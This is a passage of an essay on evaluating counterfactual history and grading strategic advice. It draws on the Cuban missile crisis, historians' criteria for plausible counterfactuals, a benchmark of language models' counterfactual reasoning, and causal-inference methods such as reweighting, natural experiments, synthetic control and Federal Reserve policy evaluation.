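2. Cotenability: the antecedent can coexist with everything else the argument assumes.
3. Historical consistency: the counterfactual follows the minimal rewrite rule.
4. Theoretical consistency: the connection fits well-established theory.
5. Statistical consistency: it also fits well-established statistical patterns.
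6. Projectability: the principle behind the connection makes predictions that somebody can test on real cases.

The last criterion stops people from inventing a principle that applies only to the case they are arguing about. If someone claims that Khrushchev would have backed down after an air strike because leaders back down when an enemy destroys their weapons, the principle should hold in other crises too.

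Lebow complains that several of these criteria are too strict for history. International relations has no generally accepted theories for a counterfactual to be consistent with. Many of the most believable antecedents, such as a wrong turn or a sudden illness, are chance events that no theory of politics covers. He is even more critical of James Fearon, a political scientist who would consider only antecedents likely to bring about the consequent and change little else. To know that a change would have just one effect, we would already have to know most of what we were using the counterfactual to find out.

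Lebow's own list has eight criteria. He keeps clarity and cotenability, and he keeps the minimal rewrite rule as a preference, since several small and realistic changes may be more believable than a single odd one. On theory, he asks only that writers state which theories and findings they rely on, so that readers can judge them. He drops the demand for statistical laws. His other four criteria concern what else has to happen:

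- The conditions needed to bring the antecedent about must not undermine it.
- The argument must allow for the low probability of long chains of events.
- It must consider the other effects of the change.
- It must consider later developments that could return history to its original course.

Lebow says that meeting all eight will not prove a counterfactual true, though the criteria help to weed out bad ones.

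Levy also relaxes the rules on theory and statistics. No statistical evidence could settle whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq if he had won the 2000 presidential election, but other evidence helps. The political scientist Frank Harvey studied Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of American intelligence, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war. Levy is stricter than Lebow about time and wants short horizons. He also wants every counterfactual compared with its strongest rival.

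### Assumptions that cannot all be true

Even careful work can fail the test of cotenability. The economist Robert Fogel argued that without railroads the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly, partly because people would have had a strong reason to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a country with the technology to build cars would almost certainly have built railroads too. Fogel's argument therefore assumed a technology that would probably have led to railroads, contradicting its premise that there were none. Levy notes that Fogel's argument might avoid this problem if laws or political pressure had blocked railroads but not cars.

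Lebow's best example concerns the missile crisis. Richard Nixon narrowly lost the 1960 election to Kennedy. He was more hawkish and would not have had McNamara arguing for restraint, so it seems reasonable to suppose he would have bombed the missile sites. But for the same reasons, Nixon might well have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961, when American-backed Cuban exiles tried to overthrow Fidel Castro. If Castro had fallen, Khrushchev would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to.

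A plan can fail in the same way. McCone's plan called for a 72-hour ultimatum before any bombing. An adviser who recommends it cannot also assume that the bombers will find the missiles where the spy planes photographed them, because the Soviets would have time to hide them. The adviser could still defend the plan, but only with a lower estimate of what the bombing would destroy.

### Why long stories are usually wrong

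The probability of a chain of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps, with each step judged on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

P(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose an adviser warns that an air strike on Cuba will lead to a wider nuclear war. The adviser predicts that the bombers will miss some of the missiles, the United States will invade to destroy the rest, Soviet troops will fire a short-range nuclear weapon at the landing, the Americans will respond with one of their own, and the fighting will spread beyond Cuba. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so it probably won't happen even though each step is likely.

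In Lebow's deliberately wild example, Mozart lives to 65, develops an alternative to romanticism, and thereby prevents both world wars and the Holocaust. Even if each of five steps had a 50% chance, the whole chain would have only about a 3% chance.

A 0.33 probability of nuclear war is an excellent reason not to bomb, so a grader should not dismiss the warning as too unlikely. That figure also covers only this route to war, and there may be others. If war still had a 20% chance whenever the chain broke, the total would be 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2, or about 0.46. Lebow therefore asks writers to say whether they are predicting one particular world, any world of a certain kind, or simply a world different from ours. He adds that the low probability of any one alternative does not make the actual course of events inevitable.

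Long chains are also uncertain because they give people time to react. Levy's example is Lebow's own argument that if the archduke had survived in 1914, Russia's growing power would have forced Germany by 1917 to replace its plan for a quick attack on France with a defensive strategy, making war much less likely. Levy finds this believable, but thinks German leaders would have too, and so would have had a strong reason to start a war before it came true.

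Sometimes a new trigger replaces the missing one. In 1965 a Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku helped set off the escalation of the Vietnam War. McGeorge Bundy, by then Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, compared such attacks to streetcars, because another would be along soon if you missed one. For a crisis adviser, this means destroying the missiles in Cuba would not have been enough if the Soviets could send more.

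Lebow expects peace without the assassination of Franz Ferdinand, while Levy expects war. Levy would decide between the two counterfactuals by judging both by the same criteria, starting with whether the other conditions that pushed Germany towards war in 1914 would have lasted another two or three years. Graders of advice can do the same by writing down an option's most likely good and bad results, then looking for evidence that favours one over the other.

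### Parlour games

The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals in 1961 as a parlour game. Levy summarizes three complaints from Carr and other critics: writers choose their starting points arbitrarily, have no evidence for what follows, and make history come out the way they would have liked.

Lebow replies that Carr used counterfactuals too. Carr argued that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without him. Carr also called history a study of causes, and most claims about causes imply something about what would have happened without them. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, writes that scholars who study a small number of cases routinely test their explanations against imagined cases in which the cause was absent.

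But the connection between causes and counterfactuals is looser than this reply suggests. In *Why Historians (And Everyone Else) Should Care About Counterfactuals*, Nolan (2013) gives the example of an ugly building that spoils a skyline. The building is the cause, even though another ugly building might have spoiled the skyline without it. Nolan still defends counterfactuals, because historians do not work from formal models of cause and effect and would find it much harder to judge causes without asking what would otherwise have happened. For example, to judge whether King Darius's flight from the battle of Issus helped Alexander the Great to win, they naturally ask whether Darius could have held out if he had stayed.

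In 1933, the philosopher Michael Oakeshott made the more basic objection that counterfactual history is not history at all. He called it "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history." Levy readily accepts the charge of bringing in science, provided that historians state their assumptions and combine counterfactuals with other methods. Nolan adds that historians cannot avoid questions about causes even when they are only establishing facts. To use a chronicle as evidence, they have to decide what led the chronicler to write it.

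Lebow's main argument is that factual history also rests on counterfactuals, and differs from counterfactual history only in degree. Documents rarely prove why someone acted as they did, so historians infer motives from the person's character, goals and past behaviour. They would use the same evidence to work out what that person would have done in other circumstances. For a book on Cold War crises, Lebow and Janice Gross Stein searched archives in four countries and interviewed former officials, but still found no hard evidence of the motives behind some of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's key decisions.

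Some counterfactuals are better supported than some claims about what did happen. Virmajoki's example is that without the astronomer Arthur Eddington, nobody would have measured the bending of starlight by the sun's gravity in 1919. There is far more evidence for this than for any account of what became of the Roanoke Colony, an English settlement in America that vanished in the late sixteenth century.

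The historian Richard Evans, who wrote a book against counterfactual history, sees wishful thinking throughout the genre. He also argues that its writers ignore chance events that would have disrupted their imagined histories. Virmajoki answers that if chance matters so much, it also mattered in the real past. Historians can find out where, he says, only by asking how things might have gone differently. He thinks wishful thinking is easier to catch when writers state the general principles they rely on, because others can then check them.

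These replies make a good case that historians need counterfactuals, but a grader also needs to know which ones are accurate. Virmajoki admits that attempts to trace what would have followed rarely lead to agreement. Evans's complaint about wishful thinking applies to graders as much as to novelists, since a grader who dislikes bombing can easily imagine it going wrong. Lebow and Philip Tetlock found in an experiment on the missile crisis that the wording of a question can change how many alternatives experts see.

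### Would a firmer Kennedy have kept the missiles out?

After the crisis, many scholars and former members of Kennedy's administration said that Khrushchev would not have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had been firmer in 1961 during the Bay of Pigs invasion, at his summit with Khrushchev in Vienna that June, and in the dispute over Berlin. According to Lebow, they had no evidence for this claim. It still became the conventional wisdom and influenced later policy, including the American intervention in Vietnam.

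The word "firmer" is unclear. If it means sending American troops to the Bay of Pigs, Castro might have fallen. There would then have been no missiles in Cuba, but because Castro's government was gone, not because Khrushchev respected Kennedy. If it means tougher language in Vienna, Castro stays in power, and the outcome depends on what Khrushchev would have concluded from that language.

The claim assumes that leaders take more risks when they doubt an opponent's resolve. This may often be true, but Soviet evidence that emerged under Mikhail Gorbachev suggests that it was not true in 1962. Lebow reports that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve. He believed that Kennedy was preparing to invade Cuba, and he feared that the American navy would stop any missiles he shipped there to prevent the invasion. A tougher Kennedy might have increased his fear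 of an invasion and so given him more reason to send missiles. This rival counterfactual fits the Soviet evidence better than the original.

The claim is also weak because eighteen months passed between the Bay of Pigs and the photographs of the missile sites, ample time for other events to change Khrushchev's mind. Even if firmness had deterred him in 1962, he would still have had an ally to protect, and he might have tried again later.

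Khrushchev may have relied on the doubtful counterfactual that the United States would have invaded Cuba if the Soviets had not sent missiles. As Virmajoki recounts, Tetlock and Belkin reject this idea because American leaders had considered an invasion and decided that its drawbacks were too great. Virmajoki notes that this judgement also depends on the principle that leaders act consistently.

The evidence from the archives makes the claim about firmness look unlikely, but probably does not rule it out. Lebow relies here on his own research with Stein. He also suspects that Khrushchev was never clear about which of his aims mattered most, and says that Khrushchev told different officials what they wanted to hear.

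An adviser writing on 20 October 1962 could not have read any of this, but should still lose marks for presenting a guess about Khrushchev's motives as a fact. Kennedy thought Khrushchev doubted his resolve, and so concluded that he had to force the missiles out to prevent a more serious challenge over Berlin. A good adviser might have asked what Kennedy should do if Khrushchev was acting out of fear.

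### A rubric for advice

Some of the historians' criteria suit explanations of the past better than advice. To judge whether the First World War was inevitable, we need to know how easily the assassination of Franz Ferdinand could have failed, but we can judge advice without knowing how likely anyone was to take it. Historians who want to measure the effect of one cause also try to change only that cause, while an adviser in the Cuban Missile Crisis was free to combine a blockade with an offer to remove the American missiles in Turkey.

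The other criteria work well for advice with small changes. A grader could give 0, 1 or 2 points for each row of this table.

| Criterion | What the grader checks |
|---|---|
| Clarity | The advice names an action, the expected result and a date |
| Feasibility | The decision-maker had the means and authority to act on the as-of date |
| Cotenability | All the plan's assumptions can be true together |
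| Accuracy | The starting facts match the dossier, including its doubts |
| Connections | Every step has a reason that would also hold in other cases |
| Compounding | Confidence falls as the chain of events gets longer |
| Reactions | The adviser considers how others might undo the result |
| Rivals | The adviser judges the alternatives just as strictly |

McNamara's argument against the air strike would do well. He named the action, said how many sorties it would take, estimated how many Russians would die and how many missiles would survive, and expected an invasion to follow. He also admitted the faults of the blockade he preferred. The argument would lose a point or two because he gave his probabilities in words, so the grader would have to guess how confident he was.

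Graders should use the dossier for all eight rows, because these measure the quality of the adviser's reasoning on the as-of date. They should use the second file, which contains information that came out later, to judge separately what the option would probably have led to. With that information, the air strike looks worse than McNamara knew, because of the short-range nuclear weapons. If the two judgements go into a single score, a lucky guess can make up for poor reasoning.

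That second judgement should be a probability, and several graders should write theirs down independently. If one puts the chance of an American invasion after an air strike at 30% and another at 90%, they cannot learn much from the test about an adviser who put it at 60%. Where there are many similar decisions, statistics may help to estimate what would have happened under the option not chosen, but few decisions are similar to those made in the Cuban missile crisis.

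### Models that skip steps

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, used a rubric to test how well language models answer counterfactual questions. They compiled 220 questions, drawing on websites such as Quora and AlternateHistory. The set has 113 questions about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 about both. None has a single correct answer, so six models wrote free-form answers and GPT-5.4 graded them in two ways.

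For the first score, GPT-5.4 broke each answer into claims and checked whether the text clearly supported each causal link between them. For the second, it rated each answer from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer kept to the premise, explained the main mechanisms and noted uncertainty. The final score, out of 100, is the average of the two.

| Model | Links, science | Links, history | Rubric, science | Rubric, history | Final score, all questions |
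|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 57.4 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.1 | 57.7 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4 | 52.3 | 53.8 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4 | 49.5 | 55.8 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.9 | 49.4 | 48.3 | 43.2 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 57.7 | 49.6 | 52.2 | 46.9 | 52.0 |

All six models did worse on history and society than on science, especially on the links. This may partly reflect how they write rather than how well they understand history. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a prompt designed for causal reasoning, its link score rose from 57.4 to 68.3 on history but fell from 72.8 to 64.0 on science. The final score rose by only 2.6 points. Wang and colleagues did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

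Qwen3-Max ranked first of the six models on an older set of counterfactual questions with short correct answers, but fifth on this set of open questions. Strategic advice is much more like the open questions.

The most common fault in every model's weak answers was a missing or unsupported causal step. It appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek's. The models also drifted from the premise in 15% to 39% of weak answers. For example, a model might recommend an air strike and then describe a Soviet reaction that makes sense only if Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

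The judge's instructions cap an answer's average rubric score for certain flaws. The cap is 6 out of 10 if the answer gives conclusions without explaining how they come about, 4 if it does not address the exact premise, and 8 if it is overconfident about speculation. Graders of advice could adopt similar caps, so that good marks elsewhere cannot make up for a missing step in a fluent report.

One of their example questions is what would have happened if the United States had used women as combat pilots in the Second World War. The model predicted a modest military benefit and a large effect on women's rights after the war. It scored 5 out of 10 on average. Its lowest mark, a 3, was for failing to explain what earlier change in American society would have made the policy possible. It is reasonable to expect that explanation from a historian, but Virmajoki would say the question had already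 supplied the antecedent. A rubric for advice should leave out this criterion and check feasibility instead.

The automatic grades agreed fairly well with human final scores, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human graders. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranked the six models in the same order.

But Wang and colleagues stress that the link score measures whether an answer supports its own causal claims, not whether they are true. Suppose a model writes that a firmer Kennedy would have convinced Khrushchev of his resolve, and that Khrushchev would therefore have kept his missiles at home. Both links are explicit and point in the right direction, so the answer could get full marks for them. To notice that the second link is doubtful, the judge would need the Soviet evidence about what Khrushchev feared, which the tester would have to supply from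 the second file.

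## What one observed outcome can say about advice

If graders disagree about what an air strike on Cuba would have led to, a tester may prefer to look at many past decisions and compare how often things ended well when leaders did what the adviser recommends with how often they ended well when leaders did something else. This count is easy to make, but the tester learns very little about the advice from it.

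Statisticians call the result that would follow if a leader took a given option that option's potential outcome. Let Y(a) be the potential outcome of option a, equal to 1 if things end well and 0 if they do not, and let D be the option the leader takes. The record contains only Y(D). For Cuba in 1962, it contains Y(blockade) but not Y(air strike).

Courts face the same problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studies bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either demands cash or accepts a signature. When the judge demands cash, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime after signing. So if an algorithm recommended the signature, nobody can tell whether it was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which results they can see.

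### A hundred decisions

Suppose a tester puts 100 past decisions to an adviser. Each had two options, and the tester can tell whether each ended well.

| | Cases | Ended well | Ended badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser agrees with the leader | 65 | 39 | 26 |
| Adviser prefers the other option | 35 | 11 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 |

If the leaders had followed the adviser every time, the 65 cases of agreement would have gone as they did, with 39 successes. In the other 35, the leaders would have taken a different option, whose outcome was never observed. Anywhere from none to all of those might have succeeded, so following the adviser would have led to between 39 and 74 successes in total.

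Let r be the number of the 24 failures that the adviser's option would have turned into successes, and s the number of the 11 successes it would have turned into failures. The record contains no information about r or s. Following the adviser would have produced 50 + r − s successes, which is more than the actual 50 only if r is greater than s, that is, if more than 11 of the 35 untried alternatives would have succeeded.

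It is tempting to compare the two rows instead. Leaders succeeded 60% of the time when the adviser agreed with them and 31% of the time when it did not, as if ignoring the adviser had been costly. But both figures describe what the leaders did. The 31% is the success rate of the options the adviser rejected, and the rate for the options it preferred in those cases is missing. Two very different advisers could produce exactly the same record:

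| | Good adviser | Poor adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' success rate when the adviser agreed | 60% | 60% |
| Leaders' success rate when it disagreed | 31% | 31% |
| Untried alternatives that would have succeeded | 20 of 35 | 4 of 35 |
| Successes if leaders had always followed it | 59 | 43 |

The poor adviser is plausible. Some decisions are easy, and any sensible adviser will agree with the leader about them. Disagreements are more common in hard cases, where most options fail. An adviser who copied the leader in every easy case and chose the worse option in every hard one would produce the same large gap between the leader's success rate when they agreed and when they disagreed.

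The range from 39 to 74 is 35 points wide because the adviser disagreed in 35 cases out of 100. An adviser who disagreed in only five would have a range of five points. Advisers who imitate past leaders are therefore easy to evaluate, but they cannot be much better than those leaders.

Graders can narrow the range by applying the historians' criteria for plausible counterfactuals to the untried alternatives. If they decide that between 20% and 50% of the 35 would have succeeded, the adviser's total is between 46 and 56.5, which could be above or below 50. To conclude that the adviser would have done better, they have to defend the specific claim that the alternatives' average success rate would have been above 31%.

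### Handing out advice at random

Ben-Michael and colleagues used an experiment to get around part of the problem. In Dane County, an algorithm scored every arrestee's risk and recommended either cash bail or release on a signature. The researchers showed the recommendation to the judge in a random selection of the 1,891 hearings and withheld it in the rest. Because the selection was random, the share of people who would have offended if released on a signature was, on average, the same in both groups. Nobody knows that share, but it cancels out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's, so the researchers could measure how much the advice changed the error rate without knowing the rate in either group.

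The advice did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The algorithm alone predicted missed court dates and violent crimes less accurately than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash from too many people who would have caused no trouble. Nobody had let the algorithm decide alone, so its accuracy could only be estimated as a range, like the one from 39 to 74, but this range was narrow enough to be useful. A large language model from 2024, now long out of date, also did worse than the judge.

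The judge overruled the recommendation in about a quarter of the hearings in which he or she saw it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) shows how much the value of a recommendation depends on how people respond to it. Their responses may change whenever the adviser changes. Leaders would probably not follow this section's imaginary adviser in all 35 disagreements. If they followed it only when it was wrong, its advice would do harm even if most of it was good.

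A foreign ministry could run a trial like this on routine future decisions, such as which small aid projects to fund, but it cannot randomise decisions that leaders have already made.

### What the leader knew

A tester might instead look for other cases in which a leader took the option the adviser prefers. Suppose 100 leaders considered an air strike, and each had a secret report on whether the target was defended.

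| Secret report | Disputes | Strikes | Successful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 50 | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| Defended | 50 | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 50 | 38 (76%) |

Someone with only the public record would see that 76% of strikes succeeded. But if all 100 leaders had struck, the success rate would have been 55%, with 45 successes against undefended targets and 10 against defended ones. The report is a confounder, meaning it influenced both the leader's choice and the result. An adviser who recommends a strike because strikes usually work is relying on the judgement of leaders who mostly struck when they had good reason to.

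In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the two figures are:

P(success | strike) = 0.76

P(success | do(strike)) = 0.55

P(success | strike) is the chance of success when we see that a leader chose to strike. P(success | do(strike)) is the chance of success when somebody imposes the strike, whatever the report the leader read contains. An adviser who has not read the report needs the second probability.

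If the reports survive, the tester can correct the record by reweighting it. Leaders struck 80% of undefended targets, with 36 successes, and 20% of defended ones, with 2 successes. Dividing the successes in each group by the chance of a strike gives 36/0.8 + 2/0.2 = 45 + 10 = 55, the correct number of successes if leaders had struck all 100 targets.

The correction needs two conditions. The first, unconfoundedness, is that the tester has a record of everything that influenced both the choice and the result. This is hard to meet in diplomacy, where a leader's sense that the other side is bluffing may come from a conversation nobody wrote down. The second, overlap, is that leaders in every kind of situation sometimes took each option. If no leader had ever struck a defended target, the second term would be 0/0, and weighting could not fix that. If only one had, the result of that strike would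 be used to represent all 50 disputes.

Strategic advice often fails the overlap condition. No country has bombed a superpower's nuclear missiles, so there are no past cases to reweight for Taylor's proposed air strike. A statistical model could still produce an estimate by extending a pattern from strikes on weaker countries, but the estimate would depend on the assumption that the pattern holds for a superpower.

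### Forecasts for options nobody took

The tester could score the forecasts behind the recommendation instead of the recommendation itself. Economists and computer scientists have studied a version of this problem in decision markets, where people bet on what each option would lead to and an organisation then picks the option with the best predicted outcome. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed these markets in 1999, suggested cancelling all bets on the options not taken.

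Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this gives forecasters a reason to lie. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. The last forecaster agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays forecasters for improving on the previous forecast, but only for the option the company chooses.

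If the forecaster is honest, the company chooses wind, and the forecaster earns nothing for leaving the wind forecast unimproved. If the forecaster claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the forecaster earns a reward for improving the solar forecast's expected Brier score from 0.33 to 0.22. The company then has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

Chen and colleagues prove that strict incentives for honesty require the organisation to give every option some chance of selection. It can then divide each payment by that chance, as the tester did with the strikes. If the company chooses solar only one time in ten, it multiplies the solar payment by ten, and the forecaster has as much reason to be accurate about solar as about wind. The company must therefore sometimes take an option it believes to be worse, which no president would accept when deciding on an air strike.

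They also examine a simpler arrangement, in which one expert recommends an option, and the organisation takes it and pays the expert according to the result. This needs no random choice. A tester of past decisions cannot use it, because the leader did not take the adviser's option in the cases where the two disagree.

An adviser tested on past decisions cannot improve its score by steering the leader's choice, because the choice has already been made. The tester can score its forecast for the chosen option in the ordinary way, but its claims about the other options do not affect its score. Suppose two advisers both gave the blockade of Cuba a 70% chance of removing the missiles without war. One gave the air strike a 40% chance and recommended the blockade. The other gave the air strike a 90% chance and recommended bombing. Kennedy chose the blockade and the Soviets removed the missiles without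 war, so both advisers get a Brier score of 0.09, although they gave opposite advice.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) call forecasts observationally correct if they are right about every option that might be taken, and counterfactually correct if they are right about the options that have no chance of being taken. In these terms, Othman and Sandholm showed that scoring rules generally don't ensure counterfactual correctness.

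An adviser who does not know which option the leader took has more reason to be careful, because any of its forecasts might be the one scored. This is a good reason to leave the choice, as well as the outcome, out of the dossier. But the wrong kind of forecast will still score better. In the example of the 100 disputes, the tester can score strike forecasts only where leaders struck. An adviser who always says 76% will average 0.18 on those cases. One who says 55%, the right figure for a leader who has no secret report and is deciding whether to follow the advice, will average a worse score of 0.23.

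Conditional forecasts do solve one problem, which is that people can make a plain forecast wrong by acting on it. For example, a prediction of many Covid-19 infections can lead governments to impose social distancing, which prevents the infections. Boeken and colleagues show that a forecaster can avoid this problem by giving one figure with distancing and another without, provided that the forecast affects infections only through the decision about distancing. Similarly, a warning in the summer of 1962 that the Soviets would put missiles in Cuba might have led Kennedy to stop the ships, and would then have looked like a false alarm. "If we do nothing, they will send missiles" would have been a better forecast, but nobody could have scored it once Kennedy had acted.

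### Assassins who missed

Chance sometimes creates an experiment that a tester could not run. In 1939 bad weather kept Hitler from flying back to Berlin, so he left a Munich beer hall early to catch a train. If he had stayed another 13 minutes, a bomb would probably have killed him. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2007) reasoned that if luck decides which leaders survive an attack, we can use the countries whose leaders survived to estimate what would have happened in the others had their leaders lived.

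Jones and Olken searched the archives of three American newspapers and found 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. The attacker used the weapon in 251 of them, and 59 leaders died. To check that luck was the main difference between successful and failed attacks, Jones and Olken compared eight features of the countries and leaders in the year before each attack, including war, democracy and the leader's age. Only population differed significantly, and one such difference in eight could easily be chance. Guns killed the leader about 30% of the time and explosives 7%, so they adjusted for the type of weapon.

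Autocracies were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy when the leader died than when he survived. Ten years later, they were 19 points more likely to be democracies, though the difference had mostly faded after twenty. Killing the leader of a democracy did not change its institutions.

The results on war are weaker. A leader's death seemed to intensify small conflicts and may have shortened large ones, but it had no detectable effect on whether new wars began. Jones and Olken note that, taken literally, this suggests the First World War might have started even if Franz Ferdinand had lived. That is closer to Levy's view than to Lebow's, but it barely helps decide between them, because the archduke was the heir rather than the ruler and so is not in the data. An average over more than a century could also easily not hold for 1914.

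The comparison also doesn't show what a government should expect if it supports an assassination attempt, because the government can't choose whether the attempt succeeds, and about three quarters fail. Jones and Olken therefore compared years with attempts to similar years without any. Failed attempts slightly reduced the chance of democracy, and because they were more common, this largely offset the larger increase from successful ones. On average, an attempt made a country less stable without moving it far toward or away from democracy. They call these estimates more speculative because attempts do not happen at random. Still, the evidence is against a forecast that an attempt would probably bring democracy.

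The same design could work wherever chance decided a close outcome, such as when a treaty passed or failed by one or two votes. It does not work for the blockade of Cuba, because Kennedy chose it after days of argument and for reasons that also affected how the crisis ended.

### A substitute for West Germany

When a government makes a deliberate choice, data from other countries can sometimes indicate what would have happened if it had chosen differently. West Germany reunified with East Germany in 1990, and no single country was similar enough to show how its economy would have grown without reunification. In *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2011) built a substitute by combining data from several countries.

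They started with sixteen other members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and gave each a weight between 0 and 1, with all the weights adding up to 1. They chose the weights that made the mixture as similar as possible to West Germany before 1990, by minimising

Σₘ vₘ (Xₘ − Σⱼ wⱼXⱼₘ)²

Here Xₘ is West Germany's value for characteristic m, such as inflation, Xⱼₘ is country j's value, and wⱼ is country j's weight. The number vₘ is larger for characteristics that better predict economic output. The best mixture was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. The table uses the corrected figures from *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2025).

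| Before reunification | West Germany | Mixture | Average of the 16 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (dollars) | 15,809 | 15,802 | 15,038 |
| Trade openness | 56.8 | 56.9 | 35.3 |
| Inflation (%) | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Industry's share of the economy (%) | 34.5 | 34.4 | 34.2 |

The gap between West Germany and the mixture after 1990 is the estimated effect of reunification. *Synthetic Control with Prediction Intervals* (Mendez, 2026), a reanalysis, estimates the loss at $3,465 per person by 2003, about 11% of GDP. In seven of the thirteen years, West German output was below the range that should have contained it 99% of the time if reunification had made no difference.

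Abadie and colleagues check such results with placebo tests. They pretend that reunification happened in 1975 and see whether a gap appears anyway. They also pretend that each of the other sixteen countries reunified in 1990, and compare how much worse each country's mixture fits after that date than before. Of the seventeen countries, West Germany's fit worsened the most. If reunification had no effect and each country was equally likely to rank first, the chance of West Germany doing so would be one in seventeen, or about 6%.

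Ordinary regression also compares West Germany to a weighted mixture of other countries, but the weights can be negative, as they were here for Greece (−0.09) and Portugal (−0.08). A negative weight means that the method is extrapolating beyond the countries in the data. Abadie and colleagues note that researchers rarely calculate these weights, so they do not notice this extrapolation.

Francis, in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, objects that the team left countries that did badly in the 1990s out of the comparison, which could make reunification look more harmful. He also found that the team's output figures were labelled as adjusted for inflation but were not. The erratum corrects the label and repeats the analysis with adjusted figures, which hardly changes the five-country mixture. But it uses the same sixteen countries, so it does not settle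 his objection to how they were chosen.

This method could help grade advice on slow decisions whose results are measured every year, such as whether to join a trade bloc or impose sanctions. It needs a long record from before the decision and similar countries that did not make the same choice. It would not work for the missile crisis, because there is no group of similar superpowers to combine for comparison. The estimate also covers only one aim. West German leaders may have thought national unity well worth 11% of GDP, in which case an adviser who counted only the money would have misunderstood what they wanted.

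### Grading a central bank on what it knew

*A Sufficient Statistics Approach for Macro Policy Evaluation* (Barnichon and Mesters, 2022) presents a way to judge single decisions without using their outcomes. It studies the US Federal Reserve, which sets a short-term interest rate to keep inflation and unemployment near their targets. The method needs only the Fed's own forecasts at the time, given the rate it chose, and an estimate of how a change in the rate affects inflation and unemployment. If a slightly different rate would have brought the forecasts closer to the targets, the decision was not the best one available.

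Suppose the bank expects inflation to be 0.2 points above target and unemployment 0.6 points above, and that cutting the rate by one point raises inflation by 0.5 points and lowers unemployment by 0.5 points. If the bank weights the two goals equally, it wants to minimize the sum of the squared gaps, which is now 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. A cut of 0.4 points would make both gaps 0.4 and reduce the sum to 0.32. No other change gives a smaller sum, so the bank set the rate 0.4 points too high.

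The Fed cuts interest rates when it expects trouble, which confounds estimates of the effects of rates. To deal with this, Barnichon and Mesters used the surprises in financial markets during the 30 minutes around each Fed announcement. News about the economy is unlikely to arrive in that half hour, so the surprise mostly reflects the decision itself.

Between 1990 and 2018, the Fed's rate was off by only 0.25 points on average. In June 1990 it was 0.11 points too high, which is within the margin of error. In April 2008, five months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Fed cut its rate from 2.25% to 2%. The method suggests it should have cut a further 0.37 points. The 68% confidence interval for this figure excludes zero, which is fairly weak evidence of a mistake.

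A tester could grade an adviser on the Fed's April 2008 decision by comparing the interest rate it recommends with 1.63%. That benchmark does not depend on Lehman's collapse, so the adviser gets no credit for guessing that the collapse was coming. The benchmark still involves some hindsight, because Barnichon and Mesters estimated the effects of interest rates partly from data that did not yet exist when the Fed made its earlier decisions.

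*Evaluating Policy Institutions* (Barnichon and Mesters, 2024) uses a related method to compare four periods of American monetary policy since 1879. The loss in the table combines the squared departures of inflation and unemployment from their targets. The avoidable part is the loss that a better response to events would have prevented. The last column shows how far the interest rate was from the best response to a typical shock, such as a bank panic or a jump in energy prices.

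| Period | Total loss | Avoidable loss | Average error in response (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1879–1912, before the Fed | 30.0 | 2.9 to 17.3 | 0.6 |
| 1913–1941 | 164.0 | 66.1 to 101 | 0.5 |
| 1951–1984 | 18.4 | 3.1 to 11.0 | 0.7 |
| 1990–2019 | 6.5 | 0.5 to 2.6 | 0.2 |

Judged by results, the early Fed was more than five times as bad as the passive gold standard that preceded it, when there was no central bank. But it responded to shocks about as poorly as the gold standard had. Much of the difference in results came from larger shocks, though the Fed also caused some of the damage through its own erratic policy changes. The postwar Fed had much better results than the early Fed, but its responses to shocks were slightly worse.

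The economist David Romer, in *Discussion of "Evaluating Policy Institutions"* (2024), values the method more than these conclusions. He doubts that all the shocks were bad luck. Bank panics in the 1930s came partly from a collapsing economy, which poor policy had partly caused. If the method counts the Fed's own mistakes as shocks, it makes the Fed look better than it was. He also notes that the method ignores policy's effect on average inflation and unemployment, and that about a quarter of the loss between 1951 and 1984 came from average inflation above 2%.

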